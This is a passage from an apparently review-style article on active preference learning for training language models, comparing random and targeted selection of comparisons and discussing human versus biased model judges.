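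Careful selection helped prevent these collapses. With Beaver as the judge, the Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy under random selection and none under careful selection. But the random runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points, and the difference was much smaller for most other combinations of model and judge.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because the current model's responses are already relevant and varied. They also think pretrained models already know most of what they need, so preference training mainly changes their style. Non-random selection took about 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds instead of 9), and they consider the extra time hard to justify.

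That conclusion depends on what each label costs. Three minutes of computing may cost more than extra labels when a model is the judge, but it would cost far less than a medical expert's time. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, no model above 7 billion parameters and only two sources of data. Their result isn't evidence against D-optimal design or Zhao and Jun's rule, since they tested neither.

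The candidate pool probably explains much of the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, which gives a rule that selects for large quality gaps many pairs to choose from, while responses from a single small model are more alike. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also measures gaps by the model's own implicit reward, which may not match the judge's assessment of quality. How the model's uncertainty is distributed may also matter. In *RENEW*, active selection helped when a partly trained model was uncertain about particular situations, but offered little advantage when training from scratch, because the model was about equally uncertain everywhere.

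The best evidence on the other side comes from Asghari and colleagues, who cut the number of answers needed tenfold with Gemma models. Their system uses estimates of uncertainty about the reward to guide exploration, but it also updates both the reward model and the language model as answers arrive and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. Extrapolating from much smaller experiments, they expect a thousandfold reduction with a million answers.

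### Human judges and biased model judges

Most of these experiments used models as judges, and newer work such as *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* still does. Zhao and Jun's successful test on Anthropic's data is one of the few that used human preferences. Results from other fields are less encouraging. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced answers about robot behaviour, active selection did no better than random questions for any method they tried, perhaps because the annotators wanted different things. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that none of four selection rules reliably beat random selection when training a program to detect hate speech on TikTok, whether people or language models supplied the labels. That task uses categories instead of preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence.

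Model judges also have biases, and active selection can amplify their effects. If a judge slightly favours long responses, this bias will rarely change the result when one response is much better, but it may decide near-ties. A learner that mainly queries near-ties could therefore learn more about the judge's bias towards length than about what people want.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing comparisons that remain informative about human preferences after adjusting for the judge's bias. They tested the method with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses. It reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong responses by 29.1% compared with a similar design without the adjustment, and predicted unseen human preferences better. They also show that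 the adjustment can do more harm than good if the learner estimates the bias badly.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a system that collects a limited number of human answers on selected comparisons and uses a model judge to label the rest. The language model then trains on both. A human answer is most useful when the model judge's label would misrepresent what that person wants, even if it is a high-confidence label.
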